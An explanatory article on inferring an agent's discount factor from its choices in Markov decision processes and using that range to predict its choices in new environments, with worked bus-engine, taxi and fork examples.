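# Whether an agent's discount factor, inferred in one environment, predicts its choices in another

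## What does a discount factor say about the worth of a later reward?

A discount factor is a number from 0 to 1 by which an agent multiplies a reward's worth for each step it has to wait. The closer the number is to 1, the more patient the agent. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a pigeon, a firm or a computer program. Computer scientists write the discount factor as γ, while economists usually write it as β or δ.

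Much of the interest in γ comes from trying to predict what an agent will do in one setting after observing it in another. The agent's past choices are a limited guide, because the new setting may offer different options, or the same options with different results. An observer needs some fact about the agent that stays the same across settings. The agent's attitude to delay is a natural candidate, because decisions such as whether to retrain for another job, service a machine or take a lump sum in place of a pension depend partly on how much the agent minds waiting. If a single number captures that attitude, an observer who learns it in the first setting can use it in the second.

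### An exchange rate between now and later

To an agent with discount factor γ, a reward of x that arrives k steps from now is worth γᵏx today. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 is worth 90 if it arrives after one step, 81 after two and about 35 after ten. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 100 that arrives after ten steps is worth about 0.1. A reward's time value is the amount the agent would accept now as equal to it.

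*Measuring Time Preferences*, by Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, traces this rule to the discounted utility model that Paul Samuelson published in 1937, and reports that almost all economists accepted it in the early 1980s. The rule makes the strong assumption that each further step of delay reduces the reward's worth to the agent by the same proportion, whether the step is the first or the fiftieth. This assumption allows a single number to describe how the agent discounts rewards at any delay, but data on people often contradict it, as *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) acknowledges.

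The meaning of γ depends on the length of a time step. A γ of 0.9 per year is equivalent to about 0.991 per month, while 0.9 per month is equivalent to only 0.28 per year. An observer who carries 0.9 from an environment with yearly steps to one with monthly steps without converting it will predict a far more impatient agent than the real one. Economists often report a yearly discount rate, r, instead of γ. The two are related by γ = 1/(1 + r), so a rate of 17 per cent corresponds to a γ of about 0.85.

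### Environments, policies and values

To predict what an agent with a given γ will do, the observer also needs a description of the setting. The standard description is a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

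*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. In each period, a manager keeps or replaces a bus engine, which has either low or high mileage. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and half the time the engine then moves to high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and the engine stays at high mileage. Replacing the engine costs 0.5, and the manager has a low-mileage engine in the next period.

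The numbers 1, 0.2 and −0.5 make up the reward function, which assigns to each step a number for how much the agent values what happens there. Rewards need not be money. A policy is a rule that names an action for each state, for instance "keep at low mileage, replace at high". (Economists also use "policy" for a tax or a regulation, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn their readers. Here it always means the agent's rule.)

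A policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the agent ranks policies by the expected value of the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A policy is optimal if it is the best one from every starting state. The discounted sum of rewards has infinitely many terms, but it is finite as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. For a reward of 1 at every step, starting now, the sum is 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.9.

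Nobody has to add up the infinite series term by term, because the worth of a state equals the reward now plus γ times the worth of wherever the agent lands next. For the manager who replaces at high mileage, this gives two equations:

V(high) = −0.5 + γV(low)

V(low) = 1 + γ[½V(low) + ½V(high)]

At γ = 0.9 the solution is about 5.34 for a low-mileage engine and 4.31 for a high-mileage one. A manager who kept the worn engine for good would collect 0.2 a period, worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so replacing it is much better. At γ = 0.5 the same calculation gives 0.2 for replacing and 0.4 for keeping, so the more impatient manager runs the old engine forever. The better choice changes at γ = 14/23, or about 0.61. The two managers face the same engine and rewards, and differ only in what a future profit is worth to them today.

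### A choice between two routes

*What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, 2024), the paper that addresses the prediction question most directly, opens with an even simpler case. An agent must choose between a route that gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, and a route that gives nothing immediately and then 1 at every later step, forever.

The short route is worth 1 for any γ, because its only reward is immediate. The long route is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which sums to γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.4 this is about 0.67, so the agent takes the short route. At γ = 0.9 it is 9, so the agent takes the long one. The two routes are worth the same when γ = 1 − γ, which gives γ = 1/2. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues call such a value an indifference point. The agent prefers one course below it and the other above it, and has no preference at the point itself.

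So agents with γ = 0.6 and γ = 0.95 make the same choice at this fork, although they value the long route very differently (1.5 and 19, respectively). This difference would affect their choices only if the environment changed.

### How an environment can be new

An environment may be new to the observer because the rewards have changed, because the agent's actions have different consequences, or because the same rewards arrive at different times. Each kind of change moves the indifference point at the fork, and simple variations on the example show by how much.

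| Version of the fork | Worth of the short route | Worth of the long route | Agent prefers the long route if γ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | γ/(1 − γ) | 0.50 |
| Rewards: the short route pays 3 | 3 | γ/(1 − γ) | 0.75 |
| Consequences: the long route leads nowhere half the time | 1 | ½γ/(1 − γ) | 0.67 |
| Delay: the long route starts to pay after three steps | 1 | γ³/(1 − γ) | 0.68 |

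An agent with γ = 0.6 takes the long route at the original fork. An observer who expected it to keep doing so would be wrong in all three altered versions. The same prediction would be wrong for an agent with γ = 0.7 only when the short route pays 3, and would never be wrong for one with γ = 0.8. An observer who knew the rewards and each agent's γ would predict all nine choices correctly.

Formally, a delay is a special case of changed consequences, represented by adding states in which the agent waits and earns nothing. It has its own row because γ bears on it most directly. Economists also count changes to the list of actions. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) consider adding or removing an option alongside changes in payoffs and in the chances of moving between states. They find that the agent's choices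 are harder to forecast under some of these changes than others when the observer must also infer the agent's rewards. The fork avoids that difficulty by assuming that everyone knows the rewards.

### Predicting a choice and recommending one

The same calculation can be used to predict what an agent will do or to work out what it ought to do. Rawat sees a divide here between two research traditions. Economists mostly want to understand behaviour, so they treat the discount factor as a fact about the agent's preferences that they have to discover. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn by trial and error to collect reward. Its researchers mostly want to produce good behaviour, and they often treat γ as a setting for the designer to choose, partly because a value below 1 makes the calculations converge.

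Mixing the two up leads to bad forecasts. A consultant who uses γ = 0.9 will advise the bus manager to replace the worn engine, and that may be excellent advice. But if the manager's own γ is 0.5, the correct prediction is that the manager will keep the engine.

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues have both uses in mind. An agent that knows its own γ can use it to choose among courses of action, as at the fork. They also describe a game in which one player must predict the other, because the first player's best move depends on the second player's discount factor. The first player, who is patient and wants high payments, chooses "up", which sets a recurring sum of 1, or "down", which sets it at 2. The second player, who wants payments low, then either pays nothing at once and the recurring sum at every step after, or pays 1 at once and receives the recurring sum at every step after. A very short-sighted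 second player takes the first option, so the first player should choose "down" and collect 2 a step. A far-sighted second player takes the second option, so the first player should choose "up" and pay 1 a step instead of 2.

### Who needs the prediction

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues write that knowledge of an agent's discount factor can "help predict their preferences in previously unseen environments", provided that the factor belongs to the agent and stays constant. In their simulation, an agent with a fixed γ of 0.9 faces 20 MDPs in a row, each with new rewards and transition probabilities, and adopts the best policy for each. The observer uses each policy to narrow down γ and is then meant to predict the next one. The published results show how closely the estimates converge on 0.9, but not how many of the next policies the observer would have predicted correctly. The simulation therefore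 supports the claim that γ can be inferred better than the claim that it predicts later choices.

Economists came to the question earlier, through practical problems such as predicting how people will respond to a new tax. Past behaviour under the old rules may contain nothing similar. Rawat and Rust give the case of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, with little variation over the years, so past purchases gave little evidence of how people would respond to a large cut. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute how owners would behave under other tax rates. In their calculations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol raised total revenue from cars, cut carbon dioxide emissions and left most citizens better off.

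The same reasoning applies to smaller decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the example of a marketing analyst who studies coupon redemptions to predict how customers will respond to an offer they have not yet seen. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the general point with a tax on financial transactions. A complete record of how investors trade now is not enough to work out the tax's effect, because the effect depends on their preferences.

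The discount factor γ is one of the preferences that matter most when the good and bad effects of a choice come at different times. Abbring and Daljord call its identification "crucial" for evaluating how agents respond to interventions that play out over time. They also report that researchers usually assume a plausible value, such as 0.95. This can lead to large errors. With yearly steps, a reward of 100 in ten years is worth about 60 today if γ is 0.95, but only about 20 if γ is 0.85.

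In *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption*, De Groote and Verboven (2019) studied a generous programme that paid households for the electricity their solar panels would produce in later years. Many households signed up, yet they discounted those future payments heavily, so De Groote and Verboven conclude that an upfront subsidy would have promoted the panels at a much lower cost to the public budget. Like the fork with changed delays, this is a prediction about an unseen environment, in which the same households receive the money earlier. The prediction is only as good as the model and the estimated γ.

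The US armed forces have had to make such forecasts about their own staff. *An Analysis of Personal Discount Rates*, a study for the US Army, describes accurate discount rates as necessary for forecasting how many soldiers will accept an offer to leave early. In the downsizing of the early 1990s, more than 65,000 people could choose between a lump sum and an annuity. Pleeter and Warner (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, found that most took the lump sum, even though the annuity was the better deal for anyone with a discount rate below about 17 per cent a year. A later offer let military personnel choose between $30,000 in cash and a more generous pension. From those choices, Simon, Warner and Pleeter (2015), in *Discounting, Cognition, and Financial Awareness*, estimated rates of about 7 per cent for enlisted personnel and between 2 and 4.3 per cent for officers. A planner who had used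 the high rates from the downsizing to predict choices in the pension offer would have expected far more people to take the cash than did. Differences between the two groups of people may explain part of the gap, but the choices they were offered also differed.

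## How can an agent's discount factor be inferred from its behaviour?

Each choice between an earlier and a later reward puts a limit on the agent's discount factor, γ. An agent that takes a reward of 10 now over 11 one step later values the later reward at no more than 10, so its γ is at most 10/11, or about 0.91. If it waits for the 11 instead, its γ is at least 10/11.

Most choices are harder to interpret, because the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. The observer therefore has to find the values of γ that make the agent's whole policy optimal. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues solve this problem for an observer who knows the rewards and the transition probabilities, and who sees what the agent does in every state. The observer must know the rewards because, for any discount factor between 0 and 1 other than the agent's own, a different reward function makes exactly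 the same policies optimal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves this result.

### A manager with one more option

The bus manager becomes a more useful example with one extra option. At low mileage, the manager can now service the engine, which earns 0.6 instead of 1 but guarantees that the engine is still at low mileage in the next period. (Replacing a low-mileage engine has the same effect and earns less, so the example leaves it out.)

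| Engine | Action | Reward now | Engine in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage | Keep | 1 | Low or high, with equal chances |
| Low mileage | Service | 0.6 | Low |
| High mileage | Keep | 0.2 | High |
| High mileage | Replace | −0.5 | Low |

Let G be V(low) − V(high), the advantage of having a low-mileage engine. Having that advantage next period is worth γG today. Replacing a worn engine lowers the manager's payoff today by 0.7, from 0.2 to −0.5, and guarantees the advantage, so it is worthwhile if γG is above 0.7. Servicing lowers today's payoff by 0.4 and removes a one-in-two chance of losing the advantage, so it is worthwhile if ½γG is above 0.4, that is, if γG is above 0.8.

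The size of G depends on γ and on the policy. For a manager who keeps at low mileage and replaces at high, subtracting one value equation from the other gives G = 1.5 − ½γG, so G = 3/(2 + γ). This policy is optimal if γG lies between 0.7 and 0.8:

0.7 ≤ 3γ/(2 + γ) ≤ 0.8

The left-hand inequality holds when γ is at least 14/23 (about 0.61), as before, and the right-hand one holds when γ is at most 8/11 (about 0.73). An observer who sees this policy can conclude that the manager's γ is between 0.61 and 0.73. The same calculation gives the range of γ consistent with each of the other policies.

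| At low mileage | At high mileage | G | Optimal if γ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 1.6/(2 − γ) | from 0 to 0.61 |
| Keep | Replace | 3/(2 + γ) | from 0.61 to 0.73 |
| Service | Replace | 1.1 | 0.73 or more |
| Service | Keep | 0.4/(1 − γ) | never |

No γ can explain a manager who services a good engine but keeps a worn one, because γG would have to be both at least 0.8 and at most 0.7. An observer would have to conclude that the assumed rewards were wrong or that the manager was not maximising a discounted sum.

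The example also shows that requiring the whole policy is demanding. A manager who starts with a low-mileage engine and always services it never has a high-mileage one, so an observer would never see what that manager would do with it. That doesn't matter here, because servicing alone proves that γ is at least 0.73. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues leave the general problem of partly observed policies to future work.

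### Smallwood's theorem

The pattern in the table holds for every MDP with finitely many states and actions. In *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting*, Smallwood (1966) worked out how the best policy depends on the discount factor, to help decision makers who do not know precisely which one to use. In the version of the theorem that Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues use, the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout. The policies of neighbouring intervals differ in only one state, and at the boundary they have the same value from every starting state. The intervals are called optimal policy regions, and the boundaries are indifference points like the one at the fork.

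Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) explain in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* why the number is finite. The value of a fixed policy from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, such as the 3/(2 + γ) above. The difference between two such ratios is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is zero either for every γ or for only finitely many. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies, so one can overtake another at only finitely many values of γ.

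The rule that only one state changes holds because, at any given γ, a policy that picks an optimal action in every state is itself optimal. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) restates this property. At a boundary, the old action and the new one are both optimal, so the agent can switch one state at a time and its policy stays optimal. Two states can reach their boundary together. In an environment with two copies of the fork, for example, both choices would switch at γ = 1/2. The theorem covers this case by allowing a region of zero length at 1/2, in which the agent has switched at one fork but not the other.

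In a taxi problem from Ronald Howard's 1960 textbook, the switches happen one after another. Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, consider a version with three states and two actions in each. The first action always earns more immediately, but the second is more likely to take the driver to state 2, where fares are highest.

| State | Earned now by first action | Earned now by second action | Driver switches to the second action at γ of about |
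|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.75 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 0.52 |

As γ rises, the driver switches to the second action first in the states where doing so sacrifices the least immediate reward. The driver gives up 1 in state 2 at a low γ, but gives up 5.25 in state 1 only at a high γ. An observer who sees the driver choose the second action in states 2 and 3 and the first action in state 1 can infer that the driver's γ is between 0.52 and 0.79.

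### The region that reaches up to 1

The last region always extends up to 1 but does not include it. A policy that is optimal for every γ from some value upwards is called Blackwell optimal, after the mathematician David Blackwell. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that Blackwell proposed looking for such policies in 1962 because, without discounting, an endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, which makes policies hard to compare. He also proved that every finite MDP has one. The proof again uses the fact that two policies can change places only finitely many times. After the last change, whichever policy is best stays best.

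The bus manager's Blackwell-optimal policy is to service at low mileage and replace at high mileage, which is optimal for discount factors from 8/11 up to 1. The taxi driver's Blackwell-optimal policy is to take the second action in every state.

An observer learns only a lower limit on γ from Blackwell-optimal behaviour. A manager who services the engine could have a γ of 0.75 or 0.999, and an observer can't tell which from this environment. The limit is more informative the closer it is to 1, and in some environments it is extremely close. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reports constructions with n states in which 1/(1 − γ) at the limit is of the order of 2 to the power n/3. With 60 states that is about a million, so even an agent with a γ of 0.999 would be too impatient to follow the Blackwell-optimal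 policy.

### Testing a policy at one value of γ

The bus example was small enough to solve by comparing two numbers. Larger environments need a general test of whether a policy π is optimal at a given γ.

Write q_π for the list of expected immediate rewards under the policy, with one entry for each state, and P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities. If v is the list of what each state is worth under the policy, then

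v = q_π + γP_π v

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP_π)v = q_π, where I is the identity matrix. Hence

v = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ q_π

Now suppose that the agent takes some action a once and then returns to its policy. This is worth q_a + γP_a v, where q_a and P_a are the rewards and transition probabilities of action a. If the policy is optimal, the detour cannot be an improvement from any state, so v ≥ q_a + γP_a v. Rearranging this and substituting for v gives the test that Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues use:

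(I − γP_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ q_π ≥ q_a for every action a

The inequality has to hold in every state. Although it considers only a single detour, it also rules out any gain from repeated detours. If one detour never helps, then adding a second does not help either, nor does adding a third. Repeating the argument without end shows that no other policy is worth more than v.

For the manager who keeps a low-mileage engine and replaces a high-mileage one, the low-mileage engine is worth 1.81 at γ = 0.65 and the high-mileage engine is worth 0.67. Servicing the low-mileage engine once would be worth only 0.6 + 0.65 × 1.81, or 1.77, and keeping the high-mileage engine for one more period would be worth only 0.64, so the policy passes. At γ = 0.8, the policy fails because a low-mileage engine is worth 2.86 under it, while servicing once would be worth 2.89.

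### Solving for the boundaries

The test gives a yes-or-no answer for one value of γ. To find the boundaries of a region, the observer must find the values of γ at which the answer changes.

Let π and π′ be two policies that differ in only one state. At an indifference point both are worth the same from every state, so a single list v satisfies both of their value equations:

v = q_π + γP_π v

v = q_π′ + γP_π′ v

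Subtracting the second equation from the first removes v from the left-hand side. The policies agree in all states but one, so every row becomes 0 = 0 except the row for that state, which is

Δq + γΔP(I − γP_π)⁻¹ q_π = 0

Here Δq is the difference in immediate reward between the two policies in that state, and ΔP is the difference in their transition probabilities. The only unknown is γ. Multiplying through by the denominator gives a polynomial equation in γ, and its roots between 0 and 1 are the candidate indifference points.

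In the bus example, let π be the policy of keeping at low mileage and replacing at high, and let π′ keep in both states. They differ at high mileage, where Δq = −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7. Replacing leads to low mileage and keeping leads to high, so applying ΔP to V gives V(low) − V(high), which is G. The equation becomes −0.7 + γG = 0, the same condition as before, with the root γ = 14/23.

The indifference equation is one row of the optimality test with "=" in place of "≥". So an observer can find every boundary of a policy's region by comparing the policy with its one-state variants. Allamigeon and colleagues prove from first principles that these comparisons are enough, because if any policy is better than the observed one, some one-state variant is better too. With 100 states and 10 actions in each, this reduces the number of comparisons from 10¹⁰⁰ to 900.

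### Algorithm 1, step by step

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues combine the test and the equation in their Algorithm 1, which takes the MDP and the observed policy as inputs.

1. List all the policies that differ from the observed one in exactly one state. With N states and M actions there are N(M − 1) of them.
2. For each variant, solve the indifference equation and note the roots between 0 and 1.
3. Run the optimality test on the observed policy at each root, and discard the roots at which it fails.
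4. Put the remaining roots in order, starting from 0. Test the observed policy at the midpoint between each pair of neighbours. If it passes, add the interval between them to the answer.
5. Test the observed policy halfway between the largest root and 1. If it passes, add everything from that root up to 1. The policy is then Blackwell optimal.

One midpoint is enough to decide a whole interval, because the policy cannot gain or lose its optimality between two neighbouring roots.

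Suppose the observed manager keeps at low mileage and replaces at high mileage. One variant keeps in both states and gives the root 14/23. The other services at low mileage and gives the root 8/11. The observed policy is optimal at both roots, so the list is 0, 0.61 and 0.73. Between these values, the policy is optimal at the midpoint 0.67 but not at 0.30. It is also not optimal at 0.86, halfway between 0.73 and 1. The manager's discount factor therefore lies between 0.61 and 0.73, inclusive.

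Step 3 matters more for a manager who services engines at low mileage and replaces them at high mileage. The roots are 8/11 and 7/11. At γ = 7/11, or about 0.64, this manager would be indifferent between replacing a worn engine and keeping it, but would do better to stop servicing. The policy is therefore not optimal at 7/11, so 7/11 is not a boundary of its region. The algorithm discards this root and correctly returns every discount factor from 8/11 upwards.

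The algorithm requires a moderate amount of computation. One optimality test takes on the order of N³ + N²M arithmetic operations, and the algorithm may have to run it about N²M times, since there are about NM variants and each can have up to about N roots. The tests therefore take on the order of N⁵M + N⁴M² operations in total, and the observer must also solve about NM polynomials. (The paper gives the last term of the total as N³M², which does not match its own counts.) For 100 states and 10 actions, the tests take on the order of 10¹¹ operations in the worst case, which a computer can easily perform.

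Solving the polynomials exactly is harder, because no general formula gives the roots once the degree reaches five. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues therefore adapt the algorithm to use root isolation, which repeatedly halves the range and counts the roots in each half until it has enclosed each root in a narrow interval. If each root is known to within δ, the region it returns falls short of the true region by at most δ at either end. This guarantee holds only if the indifference points are at least 2δ apart, and the observer may not know in advance whether they are.

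### Why the answer is a range

As at the fork, agents whose discount factors lie in the same region behave identically. The behaviour of the manager who keeps and then replaces will fit γ = 0.62 and γ = 0.72 equally well, however long the observer watches. Only observing the manager in a different environment could narrow the range.

The discount factors consistent with an agent's behaviour may also form several separate ranges. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which an agent can either receive 1 now, or receive nothing now, gain 6 at the next step and lose 8 at the step after. The second option is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. A very impatient agent takes the 1 because it gives little weight to the later 6. A moderately impatient agent chooses the second option because it values the 6 but gives little weight to the loss. A patient agent takes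 the 1 because it gives more weight to the loss.

An observer who sees the agent take the 1 can conclude only that its γ is either at most 1/4 (very impatient) or at least 1/2 (fairly patient). A single estimate could easily fall between these ranges, where taking the 1 would be a mistake. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that there is no limit to the number of separate ranges, even with only two policies. In an example with six states, they choose the rewards so that one policy is optimal when γ is below 0.2, between 0.4 and 0.6, or above 0.8, and the other is optimal in between.

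The rule that the answer is never a single point has one exception. Grand-Clément and Petrik's first example has a third option, worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². Its value peaks at 1 when γ = 3/4, where it ties with taking the 1, and it is not the best choice at any other γ. An agent that took it would seem to reveal its γ exactly. Algorithm 1 would miss this, because it tests the policy on either side of 3/4, where the policy fails. This matters little in practice, because an agent would need a γ of exactly 3/4 to choose this option, and even then would have no reason to prefer it to the 1.

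Observing when an agent switches actions is a more useful way to infer its discounting precisely. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) does this for an agent in continuous time whose rewards are known. When the agent switches, the two actions must have equal value to it, so each switch gives an equation, whereas an ordinary choice gives only an inequality. The method fits a whole discount function by minimizing the differences between the two actions' values at the switches.

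### Agents that are only nearly optimal

The exact method assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. Real agents make small mistakes or may not bother to pursue small gains, and the method can then give the wrong range for γ or none at all. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues allow for this with a tolerance ε. A policy is ε-optimal at a given γ if its value from every state is at least (1 − ε) times that of the best policy.

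Even a small tolerance can remove all the information from a choice. An agent that takes 10 now over 11 at the next step has a γ of at most 10/11 if it is exactly optimal. If it tolerates a loss of 10 per cent, its choice requires only that

10 ≥ 0.9 × 11γ = 9.9γ

This is true for every γ below 1, so the choice gives no information about γ. But if an agent waits for the 11, then 11γ ≥ 9, so its γ is at least 9/11, or about 0.82.

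Carelessness distorts the inferred discount factor less when the stakes are larger. If an agent takes 10 now over 20 at the next step, its γ is at most 0.5 if it always picks the option it values most, and at most 0.56 if it may accept an option worth up to 10 per cent less. An observer who suspects that the agent is careless should therefore give more weight to choices in which a mistake would have lost it a lot of reward.

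Finding the ε-optimal range in a larger environment takes more work than Algorithm 1. The observer first has to find all the optimal policy regions, then compare the observed policy with the best policy in each. These two policies may differ in many states, so the one-state shortcut no longer applies, and the comparison involves several polynomials of up to twice the degree.

| At low mileage | At high mileage | γ if exactly optimal | γ if the manager tolerates a 10% loss |
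|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 0 to 0.61 | 0 to 0.63 |
| Keep | Replace | 0.61 to 0.73 | 0.59 to 0.86 |
| Service | Replace | 0.73 or more | 0.64 or more |
| Service | Keep | none | 0.59 to 0.63 |

The range of γ for the manager who keeps and then replaces becomes more than twice as wide. A γ near 0.6 can now explain the policy that no γ could explain before, because all of the manager's options are worth almost the same there. The ranges also overlap, so managers with the same γ may behave differently.

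Some widening of the inferred range is inevitable, because a policy does not suddenly become bad when γ crosses a boundary. Feinberg and He prove a limit on how fast values can change with γ. For instance, if γ rises from 0.80 to 0.81, the best policy's value in any state changes by at most about 5 per cent of the largest value across all states.

The percentage loss, however, depends on what counts as zero reward. Adding the same positive amount to every reward never changes which policy is best, so the exact regions stay the same, but every percentage loss shrinks. At γ = 0.5, a manager with a worn engine who follows the policy of servicing and replacing gets 0.1 instead of the 0.4 available from keeping it, a loss of 75 per cent. If the observer adds a fixed income of 10 per period to the rewards, the values become 20.1 and 20.4, and the loss is only 1.5 per cent. Behaviour that ruled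 out γ = 0.5 is now well within the tolerance. If the best available value is negative, the definition breaks down, since 90 per cent of −10 is −9, which even the optimal policy does not achieve. An observer who wants to allow for mistakes therefore has to decide what counts as zero reward, which they would not need to do if they assumed exact optimality.

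## When does the inferred discount factor settle a choice in a new environment?

An agent that takes the long route at the fork, giving up 1 now for 1 at every later step, has a discount factor γ of at least 0.5. Suppose someone then offers it 4 now or 10 at the next step. Waiting is worth 10γ, so the agent will wait if its γ is above 0.4. An observer who saw only the choice at the fork can't tell where γ lies between 0.5 and 1, but can still predict that the agent will wait, because that whole range is above 0.4.

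The observer cannot predict whether the agent will take 5 now or wait three steps for 8. Waiting is worth 8γ³, which exceeds 5 only if γ is above about 0.855. Agents with γ = 0.6 and γ = 0.95 both take the long route at the fork, but the first would take the 5 and the second would wait for the 8.

### The prediction rule

Both results follow from one rule. The observer finds the range of γ that fits the observed behaviour, for instance with Algorithm 1, and works out the optimal policy regions of the new environment. If the inferred range lies inside one region, the agent will follow that region's policy in every state. If the range crosses a boundary, the observer can predict the agent's action only in the states where the policies on either side agree.

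Only the regions that overlap the inferred range matter. To find them, the observer can compute the best policy just above the bottom of the range, use Algorithm 1 to find the discount factor at which that policy stops being optimal, and repeat from there until reaching the top. A single choice between s now and a larger reward L after k steps has only one boundary, at γ = (s/L)^(1/k).

In the taxi problem, the observer can make only a partial prediction. The driver switches to the action that pays less immediately at a γ of about 0.14 in state 2, 0.52 in state 3 and 0.79 in state 1. If the agent from the fork takes over the taxi, the observer can predict that it will choose this action in state 2, but not what it will do in states 1 and 3. However, a driver patient enough to choose the action in state 1 will also choose it in state 3, so only three of the eight possible policies remain.

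An observer has to check the whole inferred range of the discount factor γ, not just its two ends, because a policy can be optimal in several separate ranges, as Grand-Clément and Petrik showed. Suppose γ is between 0.5 and 0.9, and the agent can either take 12 now or gain 35 at the next step and lose 25 at the step after. The second option is worth 35γ − 25γ². This is 11.25 at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, so the agent would take the 12 at either end of the range. But between 0.6 and 0.8 the second option is worth more than 12, so the agent would choose it.

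### Combining observations

If the agent has the same γ in several environments, that γ must lie in the range inferred from each of them. Suppose the agent from the fork later takes 9 now over 10 at the next step. Its γ is then at most 0.9, so the two choices together imply a γ between 0.5 and 0.9.

| Offer | Agent waits if γ exceeds | Prediction from the fork alone | Prediction from both observations |
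|---|---|---|---|
| 4 now or 10 at the next step | 0.40 | Waits | Waits |
| 5 now or 8 in three steps | 0.855 | None | None |
| 5 now or 8 in five steps | 0.91 | None | Takes the 5 |
| 19 now or 20 at the next step | 0.95 | None | Takes the 19 |

The fork gave the observer only a lower limit on γ, so the observer could predict only when the agent would wait. With an upper limit as well, the observer can also predict that the agent will refuse to wait when the extra reward is small or the delay is long. The observer still can't predict whether the agent will wait three steps for 8, because the threshold for that offer is still inside the range of possible γ.

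Sometimes the ranges of γ inferred from two choices don't overlap. An agent that took the long route at the fork and then took 4 now over 10 at the next step would need a γ of at least 0.5 for the first choice and at most 0.4 for the second. The observer would then know that some assumption was wrong, but not which one.

### Which observation to make next

An observer who wants to predict only the choice between 5 now and 8 in three steps should look for another choice with the same threshold. An offer of 171 now or 200 at the next step would work, since its threshold is also about 0.855. Whichever option the agent takes, the observer will know whether it would wait for the 8.

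An offer that halves the range of possible γ is better for predicting many different choices. An offer of 7 now or 10 at the next step has a threshold of 0.7, so either answer would cut the range's width from 0.4 to 0.2. But this offer may not settle the choice about the 8. If the agent takes the 7, its γ is at most 0.7 and it would also take the 5. If it waits, its γ could be on either side of 0.855. Repeating the offer of 4 or 10 would only be useful as a check on the assumptions.

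Psychologists use the halving method on people. In *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel*, a brain-stimulation study, participants chose between options such as €200 now and €400 in a month. Each new immediate amount was halfway between the last one they had accepted and the last one they had rejected. Six consistent answers narrow what the delayed €400 is worth to a participant now to a range of about €6.

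A computer can estimate a person's discount rate in fewer questions by choosing each one to reduce the expected uncertainty as much as possible. Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, compared such a method with a conventional one that raised or lowered the immediate reward after each answer. They tested 58 students twice with each method on each of two visits, and measured how many questions it took for the two estimates from a visit to agree closely (a reliability of 0.9). The adaptive method needed seven questions on the first visit and six on the second. The conventional method needed 39 on the second visit and had not reached that reliability after 42 on the first. Ahn and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic model, in which the discount rate falls with delay, instead of a constant γ. Their results show that a few well-chosen questions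 can give a repeatable estimate. Predicting other choices requires a repeatable estimate, but having one does not guarantee that the predictions will be accurate.

When the observer can choose whole environments, some uncertainty may not be worth removing. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) choose the environment where they expect acting on their current estimate to lose the most reward. This avoids collecting observations about details that would never affect a decision. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through all the environments, because they need a rough estimate before they can tell which are informative. They then pick the one that should add the most information, and need up to five times fewer demonstrations than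 the methods they compare it with. Both papers infer an agent's rewards, not its γ, but the same reasoning applies. If none of the environments that matter has a boundary between 0.5 and 0.85, the observer doesn't need to know where in that range γ lies.

### When the observer has to guess

Sometimes the observer has to act without being able to observe the agent further. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three ways to choose a policy on an agent's behalf when several reward functions fit its behaviour. These methods can also be applied to a range of γ, such as 0.5 to 0.9 in the choice between a reward of 5 now and one of 8 in three steps.

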